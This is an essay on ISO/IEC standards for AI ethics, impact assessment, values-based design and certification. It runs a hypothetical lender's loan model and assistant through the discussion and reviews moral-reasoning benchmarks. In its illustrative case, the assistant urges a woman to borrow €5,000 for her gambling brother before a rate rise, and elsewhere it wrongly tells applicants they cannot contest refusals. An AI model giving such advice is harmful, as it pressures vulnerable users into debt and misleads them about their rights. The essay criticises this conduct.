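The AI themes complement those of ISO 26000, the general guidance on social responsibility, which recommends that organisations recognise their responsibilities and identify and engage their stakeholders. For the lender, ISO 26000 extends the discussion beyond the model to the business. Transparency about the model means explaining how it produced a refusal, while transparency in ISO 26000 concerns the organisation's own purposes and processes, such as why the lender automated these decisions. Labour practices, another ISO 26000 theme, would include retraining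 loan officers whose work the model now does.

The suggested practices include publishing the organisation's principles as clear statements of what it can and cannot do, and training its staff in ethics. The organisation can also set up a small team to review new projects and a senior body to decide the hardest cases. Reviewers identify the ethical issue, collect the facts, compare possible actions, decide, and later review the outcome. They can also record their decisions as precedents. For example, if a lender's reviewers once rejected postcodes as an input because they reveal ethnicity, a team that later wants to use the location of people's card payments would have to explain why that is different.

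TR 24368 also suggests that an organisation list the applications it will never pursue. It argues that AI principles tend to be utilitarian, so a large enough benefit could always outweigh a harm. It is doubtful that principles such as privacy or respect for the law are utilitarian, but the list is still a good idea. For example, a lender that has already ruled out reading applicants' private messages does not have to reconsider when someone offers it a profitable way to do so.

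### Why none of this binds the lender

TR 24368 ends its main text with a long list of questions, including whether a person subject to an algorithmic decision can legally examine and contest the reasoning behind it, and whether people have a means of redress. A lender could answer "no" to both without violating the report, because a technical report contains no requirements.

This reflects the approach of SC 42, which, according to Lewis, Filip and Pandit in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, addresses the broader subject of trustworthiness instead of treating AI ethics directly as a matter for normative standards. The lender can still make parts of the report binding on itself. If it writes "every applicant can contest a refusal" into its own requirements for the management system, ISO/IEC 42001 requires its internal auditors to check this.

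The planned successor is ISO/IEC TS 22443, which has the title *Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*. ISO/IEC opened the project's ballot in May 2023 as a planned International Standard, numbered 42104, but by September 2023 the project was for a technical specification instead. The final text reached the approval stage on 18 May 2026, and anyone citing it should first check the catalogue for a published edition.

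According to its scope, TS 22443 gives guidance on identifying and addressing ethical concerns during a system's life cycle, and expands the existing standards on governance, management and impact assessment. Once it is published, the lender could tell a customer which recommendations it follows, but an auditor could not fail the lender just for not following them, because they are only guidance.

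### Assessing effects on people

ISO/IEC 42001 sets stricter requirements for impact assessment than for ethics in general. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to assess the potential consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. The controls in A.5 cover the assessment process, its documentation, and effects on individuals and society. The lender can exclude an A.5 control if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability, but it cannot exclude clause 6.1.4.

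ISO/IEC 42005 offers a method for this assessment. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), uses "should" for its advice. An auditor can therefore insist that the lender assess the effects of its loan model, but can't insist that it follow ISO/IEC 42005 to do so.

The organisation should define when it carries out assessments and how thorough they need to be. It may reserve full assessments for high-risk systems, provided it documents what counts as high-risk. It can use a shorter assessment first to identify those systems.

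The questions in that short assessment need care. If the lender asks only "Does this system decide who gets a loan?", the loan model gets a full assessment and the assistant does not. Yet the assistant may stop hundreds of people from contesting a refusal if it wrongly tells them they cannot. The draft recommends considering a single assessment for interconnected systems, which would make this problem easier to spot.

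**Whose interests to consider.** The draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* defines an interested party as broadly as TR 24028 defines a stakeholder, so applicants' families count as well as applicants. The published edition (2025) has separate subclauses for directly affected parties and other relevant parties.

An assessment can consider people's interests without consulting them. The draft's examples of people who can contribute include staff from research, marketing, security and legal departments, and labour representatives. Loan applicants could be included only as "other relevant interested parties". The lender should interview people it refused, because its current customers are all people the system approved.

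**Benefits, harms and misuse.** The published edition covers benefits as well as harms, with a taxonomy of both in an annex. The lender's list could include benefits such as quick decisions and lower costs, and harms such as wrongful refusals and unaffordable debts. These fall on different people, so a quick decision for one applicant does not make up for the wrongful refusal of another.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, an officer might approve every recommendation of the loan model without reading the file. The definition does not obviously cover criminals who attack the system, since they are not its intended users, so the lender needs security tests as well. The draft also defines unintended use as any use for which the system was not designed. For instance,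 the lender's marketing department might use the model's scores to find people desperate enough to accept an expensive loan.

**How severe an effect is.** The published edition has a subclause on setting thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. Restricted uses are those that laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. Sensitive uses are those that can have a significant adverse impact on people, which surely includes deciding on loans. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* explains that organisations should set the criteria themselves and define who must approve such uses.

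TR 24368 summarises a Canadian government directive that sets out four levels of effect, from reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual, each with its own procedural requirements. A wrongly refused loan would rank low if the applicant wanted a new sofa and could borrow elsewhere the next week, but much higher if she needed the money for a deposit on a flat and became homeless. The lender often does not know which has happened, so it would be safer to rate the loan model by the more serious cases the lender can foresee.

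The published edition has headings for recording the system and its purpose, the data, the algorithms and models, the place of use, the interested parties, the effects, and the measures that address them. An annex provides a template. The lender can attach its one-page accuracy record instead of describing the tests again.

The organisation should consider a new assessment when the system's use, data, performance or environment changes, or when customers' expectations or the law change. CMS describes reassessment in these cases as "required", which is stronger than the final draft's wording. The draft also recommends finishing the reassessment before implementing the change. An organisation can do this for a new model version, but it can't delay outside events such as a recession. A lender should therefore decide in advance which signs, such as a sudden rise in unemployment among applicants,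 will start a new assessment.

The draft's advice on timing, scope and responsibilities sets no numerical limits. The lender can supply numbers for how many people an effect reaches, how likely it is and how long it lasts. How bad the effect is, and whether the benefits justify it, are matters of judgement. A score such as "severity 3" helps sort cases but does not measure suffering, and averaging it with other scores would give a false impression of precision.

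*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and found that risk-assessment frameworks had detailed structural requirements but too little guidance on carrying them out. The finding is about the documents as a group, but it fits the parts of ISO/IEC 42005 that leave thresholds and timing to the organisation.

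### Building values into the design

An impact assessment can identify a harm without specifying what engineers should build. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, the international adoption of IEEE 7000-2021, addresses this gap. *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, a Technology and Society article whose author wrote the standard's first draft, describes the gap as a "two-domain problem", in which innovation managers and engineers follow separate processes. A product plan therefore has to combine functional and ethical requirements. The first draft started from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the life cycle standard for systems.

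The team first describes how the system will operate, who will use it and whom it will affect. It then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, using ethical theories to draw out different kinds of answer. Stakeholders tend to identify harms and benefits when asked about consequences, what they think they are owed when asked about duties, and how the system may affect users' habits when asked about character.

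The team and the stakeholders rank the values, and the team turns the important ones into ethical value requirements, which state what the organisation or the system has to do to respect each value. The team then chooses design features according to the risk that a requirement will not be met. In its abstract, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) stresses that someone should be able to trace a value from the description of the system's operation to the features that support it.

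The team keeps this information in a value register, which records how it prioritised value-based features against others and whether validation confirmed that they worked (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). If a value does not materialise as planned, or an unexpected one appears, the team can analyse the requirements again. The magazine recommends starting the process in the earliest phases of design, but the lender's loan model is already in use, so the lender would have to apply the process to the next version.

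The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2022). The lender could use its process to find out that applicants care about equal treatment, but would still have to choose a fairness metric. *IEEE 7000-2021*, on the website arc42, describes the process as a source of material for the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001. This seems right, because interviews about values will often reveal harms that the lender's own staff missed.

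Several organisations have used the standard. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF tested it successfully, and that an associated UNICEF project for young people in Africa won an award in 2023. The university has trained more than 250 students in the method. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder of the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes applying it to an education technology project. The IEEE magazine mentions a case study with a telemedicine company.

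These examples show that teams can carry out the process, but an award or a satisfied team does not show that the process made the product better for the people affected. Testing that would require developing the same product with and without the process and comparing the results, which few companies would pay for. The lender could run a cheaper test by having one team derive requirements in its usual way and another use IEEE 7000, then asking refused applicants which list covers their concerns better.

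### From a value to a measure

Suppose refused applicants tell the lender that they want someone to listen to them. The lender states this value as "Applicants can contest a refusal". The table shows, with invented details, how the lender turns that value into a measure.

| Step | The lender's version | Standard that helps | Choice of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the concern | Ask whether refused people can contest the decision | TR 24368 | Whether to offer more than the law demands |
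| Assess the effect | Estimate how many refusals are wrongful and what they do to people | ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment; 42005 advises on it | How severe a wrongful refusal is |
| Rank the value | Put contestability above speed, but below protecting other customers' data | 24748-7000 | Whose wishes prevail when they conflict |
| Write the requirement | An officer who can reverse the decision reviews every contested refusal within ten days | 24748-7000 | How long an applicant should have to wait |
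| Design the feature | A "request a review" link in the letter, a telephone number, and a queue that shows deadlines | 24748-7000; TS 8200 for the override | How much effort to expect from applicants |
| Measure it | Share of contested refusals that an officer reviews within ten days; target 95% | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.1 | How many late reviews to tolerate |

Ethical theories help most with the ranking and the requirement. If only consequences matter, the lender could reasonably refuse to review cases where reversal is very unlikely, but if applicants are owed a hearing, it has to review those cases too. Thinking about character raises the concern that officers who see the model's recommendation first may get used to agreeing with it. The lender therefore decides to review every contested case and to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision.

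The lender has to define the measure carefully. Suppose 300 of the 2,490 people the model refused contest the decision. Officers review 279 cases within ten days and six later, and 15 are still open after the deadline. The result is 279/300, or 93%, so the lender misses its target. If it counted only finished reviews, it would get 279/285, or 97.9%, and pass because it had left out the slowest cases. The ten days should also start when the applicant sends the request. If they start when an officer opens the file, a request can wait for a month and still count as on time.

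Reviews can be on time and still be careless. The lender estimates that 920 of the 2,490 refusals, about 37%, were wrongful. If the people who contest are typical of everyone refused, about 111 of the 300 should get a different decision. If officers reverse only 12, they are probably confirming most of the model's mistakes, but the measure would still be 93%. The lender should therefore also report the share of contested decisions that officers reverse, and check a sample of the reviews.

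The measure also doesn't show who uses the procedure. If 264 of the 300 requests come from group A and 36 from group B, then 15% of the people refused in group A contest the decision, compared with about 5% in group B. Group B has the higher rate of wrongful refusals but gets much less help from the reviews. Some people in group B may find the letter hard to understand because it isn't in their first language, or they may expect nobody to listen. The lender can find out by asking some of them, and should then change the letter or the way people request a review.

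Even flawless reviews of all 300 cases would correct only about 111 of the 920 wrongful refusals. TR 24368 includes remedying harmful decisions that cannot be challenged, and the lender could extend this to people who do not know how to challenge one. Officers could review some refusals without waiting for a request, starting with applicants just below the cut-off. If officers do not have time for both, the lender has to choose between reviewing every case where the applicant asks and looking for the mistakes it is most likely to find. It should record that choice and the reason for it in the value register, so that the next head of credit risk does not mistake the choice for a technical setting.

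## Whether the standards measure moral performance

Suppose a woman tells the lender's assistant that her brother gambles and has asked her to borrow €5,000 for him in her own name, and she asks whether she should. The assistant replies that she meets the criteria and would do well to apply before the rate rises on Friday. Most people would call this bad advice, even though every fact in it is correct and the two loan officers who check 200 conversations a month against the lending rules would find nothing wrong with it.

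### Three questions under one name

"Ethical performance" can mean that an organisation deliberated properly, that its system's effects on people are acceptable, or that the system's own choices and advice are morally sound. Success in one of these senses is little evidence of success in the others. The lender could interview refused applicants, record every trade-off and still end up with a model that wrongly refuses group B twice as often as group A, while a careless competitor might buy a model that happens to treat both groups alike. Refusal figures would also not help anyone judge what the assistant told the woman about her brother.

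The table gives a verdict on each question, based on the ISO documents discussed so far.

| Question | Definition | Measure | Threshold | Duty to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation deliberate properly? | Partial: 24748-7000 and 42005 describe what to do, but not what makes a decision good | An auditor can check that the steps took place, but has no measure of their quality | None | Yes: ISO/IEC 42001 requires a documented impact assessment |
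| Are the effects on people acceptable? | Partial: TR 24368 defines fairness, but no document defines "acceptable" | For some effects, such as unequal error rates | None; the organisation sets its own | Yes, in the same assessment, but with no duty to publish it |
| Are the system's choices and advice morally sound? | None | None | None | Only if the organisation has itself named this as a risk or a requirement |

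For the loan model, the last two questions are nearly the same, because it only approves or refuses loans and any values in its cut-off are the lender's. The assistant is different because people can ask it anything, including what they ought to do.

ISO/IEC 23282, a planned standard on language systems, will probably not fill the bottom row. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes it as a project on evaluating natural language processing, which measures the quality of a system's results to assess their functional suitability. The reply about the brother could score well on that, since it answers the question and gets the rules right.

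### Eleven concerns in one entry

The closest property to a moral one in ISO's quality model is "societal and ethical risk mitigation", a sub-characteristic of quality in use in ISO/IEC 25059. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of the draft second edition, defines it as the degree to which a product or system "mitigates the potential societal or ethical risks". The definition does not explain "ethical". According to a note, the term includes privacy, fairness, accountability, labour practices, the rule of law, international norms of behaviour, professional responsibility, human control of technology, transparency and explainability, the promotion of human value, and community involvement and development.

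The list looks odd for a property of software, probably because of its history. Lewis and colleagues, two of whom worked on SC 42's documents, recall that the group that began the committee's ethics work in 2019 had to avoid adopting any specific set of values, which made it hard to use the principles of the EU, the OECD or the IEEE. The group therefore considered starting from ISO 26000, which ISO had already accepted and whose core areas include labour practices and community involvement. Those areas make sense as duties of a company but not as properties of a loan model.

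To build a single measure from this entry, the lender would first have to decide what "degree" of mitigation means. One reading compares the risk before and after the lender acts. Suppose one lender starts with a reckless design that would wrongly refuse 2,000 people and reduces the number to 1,000. Another starts with a careful design that would wrongly refuse 500 and reduces the number to 400. The reckless lender has mitigated 50% of the risk and the careful one 20%, although the careful lender wrongly refuses far fewer people. It would be better to measure the harm that remains, but that is not a degree of mitigation.

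Combining the eleven concerns into one score is also a problem, because the result depends on how they are weighted. Suppose the lender rates two models from 0 to 100 on each concern. Model X gets 40 for fairness and 80 for everything else, and model Y gets 75 throughout. With equal weights, X scores higher, at 76.4 to 75. If fairness counts double, X falls to 73.3, below Y. Nothing in the definition or the note favours either set of weights, so the lender's choice of weights would be a choice of values, which a reader could not detect from the combined score alone.

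Some concerns would also be counted twice, because transparency is a separate sub-characteristic in the same model and accountability appears under security in the product model. Others, such as respect for international norms of behaviour, have no obvious unit of measurement.

The entry is still useful as a checklist. The lender can measure privacy by the number of files the assistant opens unnecessarily and fairness by the gap in wrongful refusals, and report each result separately. For labour practices, it can describe what happened to the loan officers. The draft already defines environmental risk mitigation as a separate term, so the committee could define the remaining items separately too. Until it does, a supplier that claims a good result for "societal and ethical risk mitigation" should have to say which of the eleven items it measured.

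### Tests of moral judgement

Researchers outside ISO have tried to test whether language models reason well about moral problems, but they disagree about what such a test should measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. It takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The distinction matters even to a purchaser who cares only about good advice, because a model that only imitates good reasoning may fail on cases unlike those in the test.

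*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, tests how models reason about moral dilemmas. It consists of 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the rest, it acts on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

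The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a list of criteria, called a rubric, and another reviewed it. A criterion might be that the response identifies a relevant consideration or explains how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. A response gets 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. It doesn't need to reach any particular conclusion.

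A language model marks the responses because there are too many to mark by hand. To check its marking, pairs of experts independently marked responses to 100 dilemmas and agreed well with each other. The automated judge's F1 score against the experts was about 76% in the worst of five categories. Another judge scored 77% but cost about 80 times as much, so the researchers chose the cheaper one.

In a further test, the rubrics distinguished good, middling and poor reasoning that experts had written for 30 of the cases. Good arguments for opposite conclusions got average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias towards one side.

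According to MoReBench, neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, code and science predicted how well it did on the benchmark. The lender therefore can't assume that a more capable assistant gives better moral advice. Models also favoured particular moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty.

The scoring involves choices that would need justification in a standard. Long responses tend to meet more criteria, so the benchmark has a second score that corrects for length, with 1,000 characters as the reference. A model that averages 80 points with responses of 2,000 characters drops to 40 on this score, below a model that averages 60 with responses of 1,000. The ranking therefore depends on whether one considers a longer answer to the woman with the brother more thorough or just harder to read.

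On MoReBench, the models' responses covered only about 60–75% of what the human rubrics asked for. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test is largely responsible for these low scores. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics had listed considerations, while the models had written open-ended analyses, which wouldn't sensibly include every consideration. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task instead and, on a sample of 100 cases, measured how much of the human rubrics' content appeared in the models' rubrics.

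| Model | Content covered by its own rubric | Score for its open-ended response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that criteria be general. When they rewrote those rubrics to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. If a standard had set a pass mark of 80, a model could have passed or failed because of the rubrics' wording alone.

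Zhu and Lazar's evidence that models know a great many moral considerations is convincing, but it is less useful to a purchaser than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covers more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, yet its open-ended responses score 18 points lower. Almost any model can evidently list considerations, so the list barely separates good models from poor ones. Applicants see only a model's answers, and Zhu and Lazar themselves caution that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, while an open-ended response shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a reasonable answer.

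In a further comparison, the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones. GPT-5.4 did part of the judging, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, at 4.44. That may be a coincidence, since a consideration counted only if a separate text comparison confirmed the judgment. Still, a standard should not allow a model to judge a comparison that includes its own work.

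*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts stay stable by keeping the moral conflict in each story the same while changing how the story was told and how the model had to answer. Across four models, verdicts were fairly stable under superficial noise but highly sensitive to the point of view from which the story was told. In many cases, the test format determined whether the model blamed or excused the narrator.

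Irrelevant details and sentence framing can also change a model's moral answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional details that had no bearing on the problem, and found that unpleasant ones sometimes made models less likely to choose the helpful action. Zhu and Lazar cite shifts of more than 30% from such distractors, even in cases with little ambiguity. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model's position depended more on whether the sentence was positive or negative than on what had happened. Some apparent endorsements came from the scoring, because a test that allows only "yes" or "no" records a hesitant answer as approval.

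These results don't show that models are less steady than people, because the framing study leaves a comparison with humans to future work. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that people's judgements also shift with the framing of an outcome, with emotion and with how close they are to those involved. Some of these shifts are defensible, since many moral traditions hold that we have obligations to a brother that we don't have to a stranger. But an applicant has no reason to accept advice that changes because of an irrelevant detail, such as her mentioning the rain.

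### What a standard would need first

The requirement "the assistant shall give morally sound advice" would fail ISO's drafting rules because, as with "the system shall be fair", nobody could verify it. The European Commission applies a similar checklist to harmonised standards. According to its reply to an inquiry on AI standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. None of the tests above is ready to meet these criteria.

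A standard for moral performance would need an agreed construct, which is the thing a test is supposed to measure. MoReBench measures how many expert criteria a model's reasoning meets. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring structural conditions of competence, without a human baseline and before anyone decides which values the model should have. Both approaches are reasonable, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a committee would have to pick one or give them separate names.

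A test is valid if its score reflects what the test is meant to measure. The rubrics could distinguish good reasoning from poor, which is initial evidence of validity, but the lender would also need evidence that assistants with higher scores give better advice to real applicants. No one can infer this from dilemmas about scarce medicine.

*Agreement between raters.* Plain percentages can flatter here. Suppose two reviewers each mark 200 of the assistant's replies as sound or unsound and agree on 180, or 90%. If each calls 180 of the replies sound, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for this:

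κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The experts who checked MoReBench's judge reached 0.75, but that measures only their agreement on whether a response met a given criterion. It is harder to agree on whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, which is where people's values differ.

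A standard could require testers to ask each moral question in several wordings and report how often the verdict changes. Setting a requirement for differences across cultures is harder. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt but only partly matched the values of that language's speakers. A committee would have to decide whether the error is that the judgements vary at all or that they vary in the wrong way. It couldn't use MoReBench to decide, because 83% of the benchmark's experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and none came from Africa, South America or the Middle East.

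A narrower test would avoid much of this. People who disagree about moral theory can agree that a lender's assistant should not press someone to borrow money for a gambler, or hide from her that she would owe it herself. The lender could write 50 such cases, each in four versions that differ only in point of view, negation or an irrelevant detail. A panel that includes a debt adviser and some former applicants would mark the assistant's 200 replies without knowing which version each came from. If the verdict changed between versions in 12 of the 50 cases, the lender would report an inconsistency rate of 24%, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

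This would measure one kind of conduct in one setting, and the lender should describe it that way. It would catch the reply about the brother, which the current checks miss.

### Who should settle the values

Even for a sound test, someone must choose the criteria and the pass mark, and views differ on whether that should be a standards committee.

Lewis and colleagues doubt that international standards can settle differences in values. They would have the standards cover how a company involves the communities it affects and how it reports the outcome, so that local authorities can oversee the company. The lender would disclose its limit on wrongful refusals and how it chose that limit, and each country would judge for itself. This approach has a great practical advantage because countries with different values, such as Singapore and Sweden, could both vote for it.

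The best reply is that disclosure alone protects few people. The woman with the brother will not read a report on stakeholder engagement before she asks her question. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, concedes a related weakness. Euronews (2025) quotes him as saying that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder", and that an AI system can carry the CE mark, Europe's sign of conformity, and still discriminate. Disclosure is also not quite neutral, because someone has to decide which effects a company must report.

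Others want more measurement because they think companies neglect what nobody measures. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) proposes a framework for comparing how well ISO standards deal with ethical risks under different legal systems, and applies it to the EU, Colorado and China. Sankaran finds that voluntary standards falter where no law enforces them, and recommends mandatory risk audits, regional annexes and a privacy module. The regional annexes are the most interesting recommendation, because they would let a standard include definite values that not every region shares.

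There is some evidence of neglect. In September 2025, ETUC listed JTC 21's projects on ethics, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues, and a possible report on assessing effects on fundamental rights. The Commission had requested none of these, and the committee was to give priority to the documents the Commission had requested. The projects concern people's skills, an organisation's methods or a system's effects, and none is a test of what a system advises.

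Measuring moral performance before a sound measure exists can do more harm than admitting that it has not been measured. A developer could train a model on MoReBench's public cases until it mentioned every consideration on the list, and its advice might get longer without getting better. Sankaran's framework rates standards, so even a perfect rating would not show that any system built under them treats people well. A mandatory audit would help most where a sound measure already exists, such as error rates for different groups.

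A third group of critics accepts that somebody should set binding values but denies that standards bodies may do so. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, mentions the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights in its recommendations. BEUC wants legislation precise enough to leave standards bodies little to interpret, and an official check that a bill does not delegate lawmaking to them. The concern is new, since Europe had never before used harmonised standards and CE marking to attest compliance with fundamental rights, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Medical evidence can help a committee decide how hot a kettle's handle may get, but not how many creditworthy people a lender may refuse.

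The membership of the committees makes this worse. Euronews reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that corporate interests supplied 56% of the experts in the national bodies working on AI standards in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both findings may be right, since they cover different groups. "Independents" is also a loose category, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

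The Commission defends the committees by arguing that companies are the main users of these standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It reviews each harmonised standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations take part with EU funding. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work. But none of these safeguards applies to an ISO standard that Europe has not adopted, and a lender in another country may be using one.

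It is sensible for legislators or supervisors to decide what lenders owe applicants, and for standards bodies to specify how to test whether lenders deliver it. A supervisor could rule that no more than one in 100 replies may press an indebted person to borrow. A standard could then fix the sample size, the number of versions and the minimum kappa. This would meet BEUC's objection and most of Sankaran's, but it would leave applicants unprotected where the legislator does nothing.

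### The Ombudsman's request

Standards are drafted in private, so outsiders often find it hard to tell technical choices from value choices. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards for AI, along with the minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

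The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the affiliations. On the drafting platform, even its officials can see only which national body appointed an expert. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes from revealing who the other participants are or whom they work for without prior consent. The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and that the public therefore has no overriding interest in seeing drafts and minutes before then.

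This may be a correct reading of the law, but it is a poor answer to the complaint, because the committee chooses which harms count and who has to measure them before the Official Journal cites a standard. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry stage but cannot see who proposed a given sentence or what it replaced.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their work, and that it is trying to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission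 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The request concerns harmonised standards, so it doesn't oblige ISO to open its working groups. It could still affect ISO's work, because the two committees write some documents together under ISO's lead, including the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970. If Europe began to publish who takes part in the working groups, readers of that standard could then find out whether anyone represented the people whose refusals the log records.

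## What a certificate or claim of conformity shows

Most people who deal with the lender will never see its test records, but they may see a certificate on its website stating that the lender's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. An independent company, called a certification body, issues such a certificate after an audit. Readers can easily assume that the auditors checked more than they did.

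### Who may certify

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Any company can offer certificates, so it matters whether the company that issued a certificate is accredited. Accreditation means that an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or COFRAC in France, has examined the company's competence and impartiality. It applies to particular standards, so a company accredited to certify information security may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

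ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules for AI. A certification body may not advise the clients it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". During an audit, it can point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

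These rules stop auditors from judging their own advice. Another conflict of interest remains, because the lender chooses and pays its certification body and can switch to a more lenient one.

Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of either ten audit days or three management system audits. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, as well as methods for assessing risk, impact, data quality and bias. It must also know TR 24027, including its fairness metrics, which the lender is not required to use.

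The team also has to be competent in the technical areas within the certificate's scope. Credit scoring and language processing are different areas, so a lender that wants both of its systems covered should ask who on the team understands language models.

Audit team leaders normally need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits is enough instead. The audit of a lender certified in 2026 may therefore have been led by someone who had never taken part in an AI audit before. This was probably unavoidable for a new standard, but it is a reason to ask about the leader's experience.

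### What the auditors examine

An initial certification audit has two stages. In the first, auditors usually read the organisation's documents, check the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they find out whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal. ISO/IEC 42006 has a normative annex on audit time, and a certification body may not use its own preliminary assessment to justify a shorter audit.

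At the lender, an auditor might pick loan model 3.2 and ask for its release criteria, its test record and the name of the person who approved it. She might then choose a complaint and follow it from the applicant's letter to the corrective action. She cannot check every model and complaint this way, so she takes samples.

Suppose the lender made 60 changes to its AI systems last year and released three of them without the tests its own rules demand. If the auditor examines 15 changes at random, the chance that she sees none of the three is:

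(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.41

A clean audit report is therefore quite compatible with a few untested releases.

The auditors assess the management system, so they examine how the lender tested its model and do not have to test it themselves. They could sensibly check the lender's methods by recalculating the 84.5% accuracy from its records, but they would still be using the lender's data. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the team to be able to trace signs of incidents with serious effects on people back to the responsible part of the management system. For example, if complaints suggest that an update led to 300 wrongful refusals, the auditors should be able to work out which step of the release procedure failed.

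Auditors may never see the model's code. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client whether it will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it can't audit adequately without that information, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A reader who wants to know how deep the audit went can ask the client what it withheld.

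Even full conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 leaves a lot unknown. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an imaginary operator of autonomous vehicles. For each question, they recorded whether the operator conformed, then scored the underlying practice on five dimensions, including whether the operator monitored it and whether it was connected to the technical system. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the questions, but only 34.3% of the conforming practices were rated "high assurance". Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

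The researchers invented the operator's evidence, so these percentages don't describe real companies. The example does show how a practice can satisfy a clause and still offer little assurance. If the lender began checking 200 conversations a month in September, it could conform in November with two months of results. Surve and colleagues also acknowledge that their software gives the same answer only for the same inputs, and two assessors might score the same practice differently.

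### What the certificate must not be taken to mean

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The lender may announce that its management system is certified, but it may not put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in the assistant's chat window, where an applicant would naturally think it applied to the advice she is about to receive.

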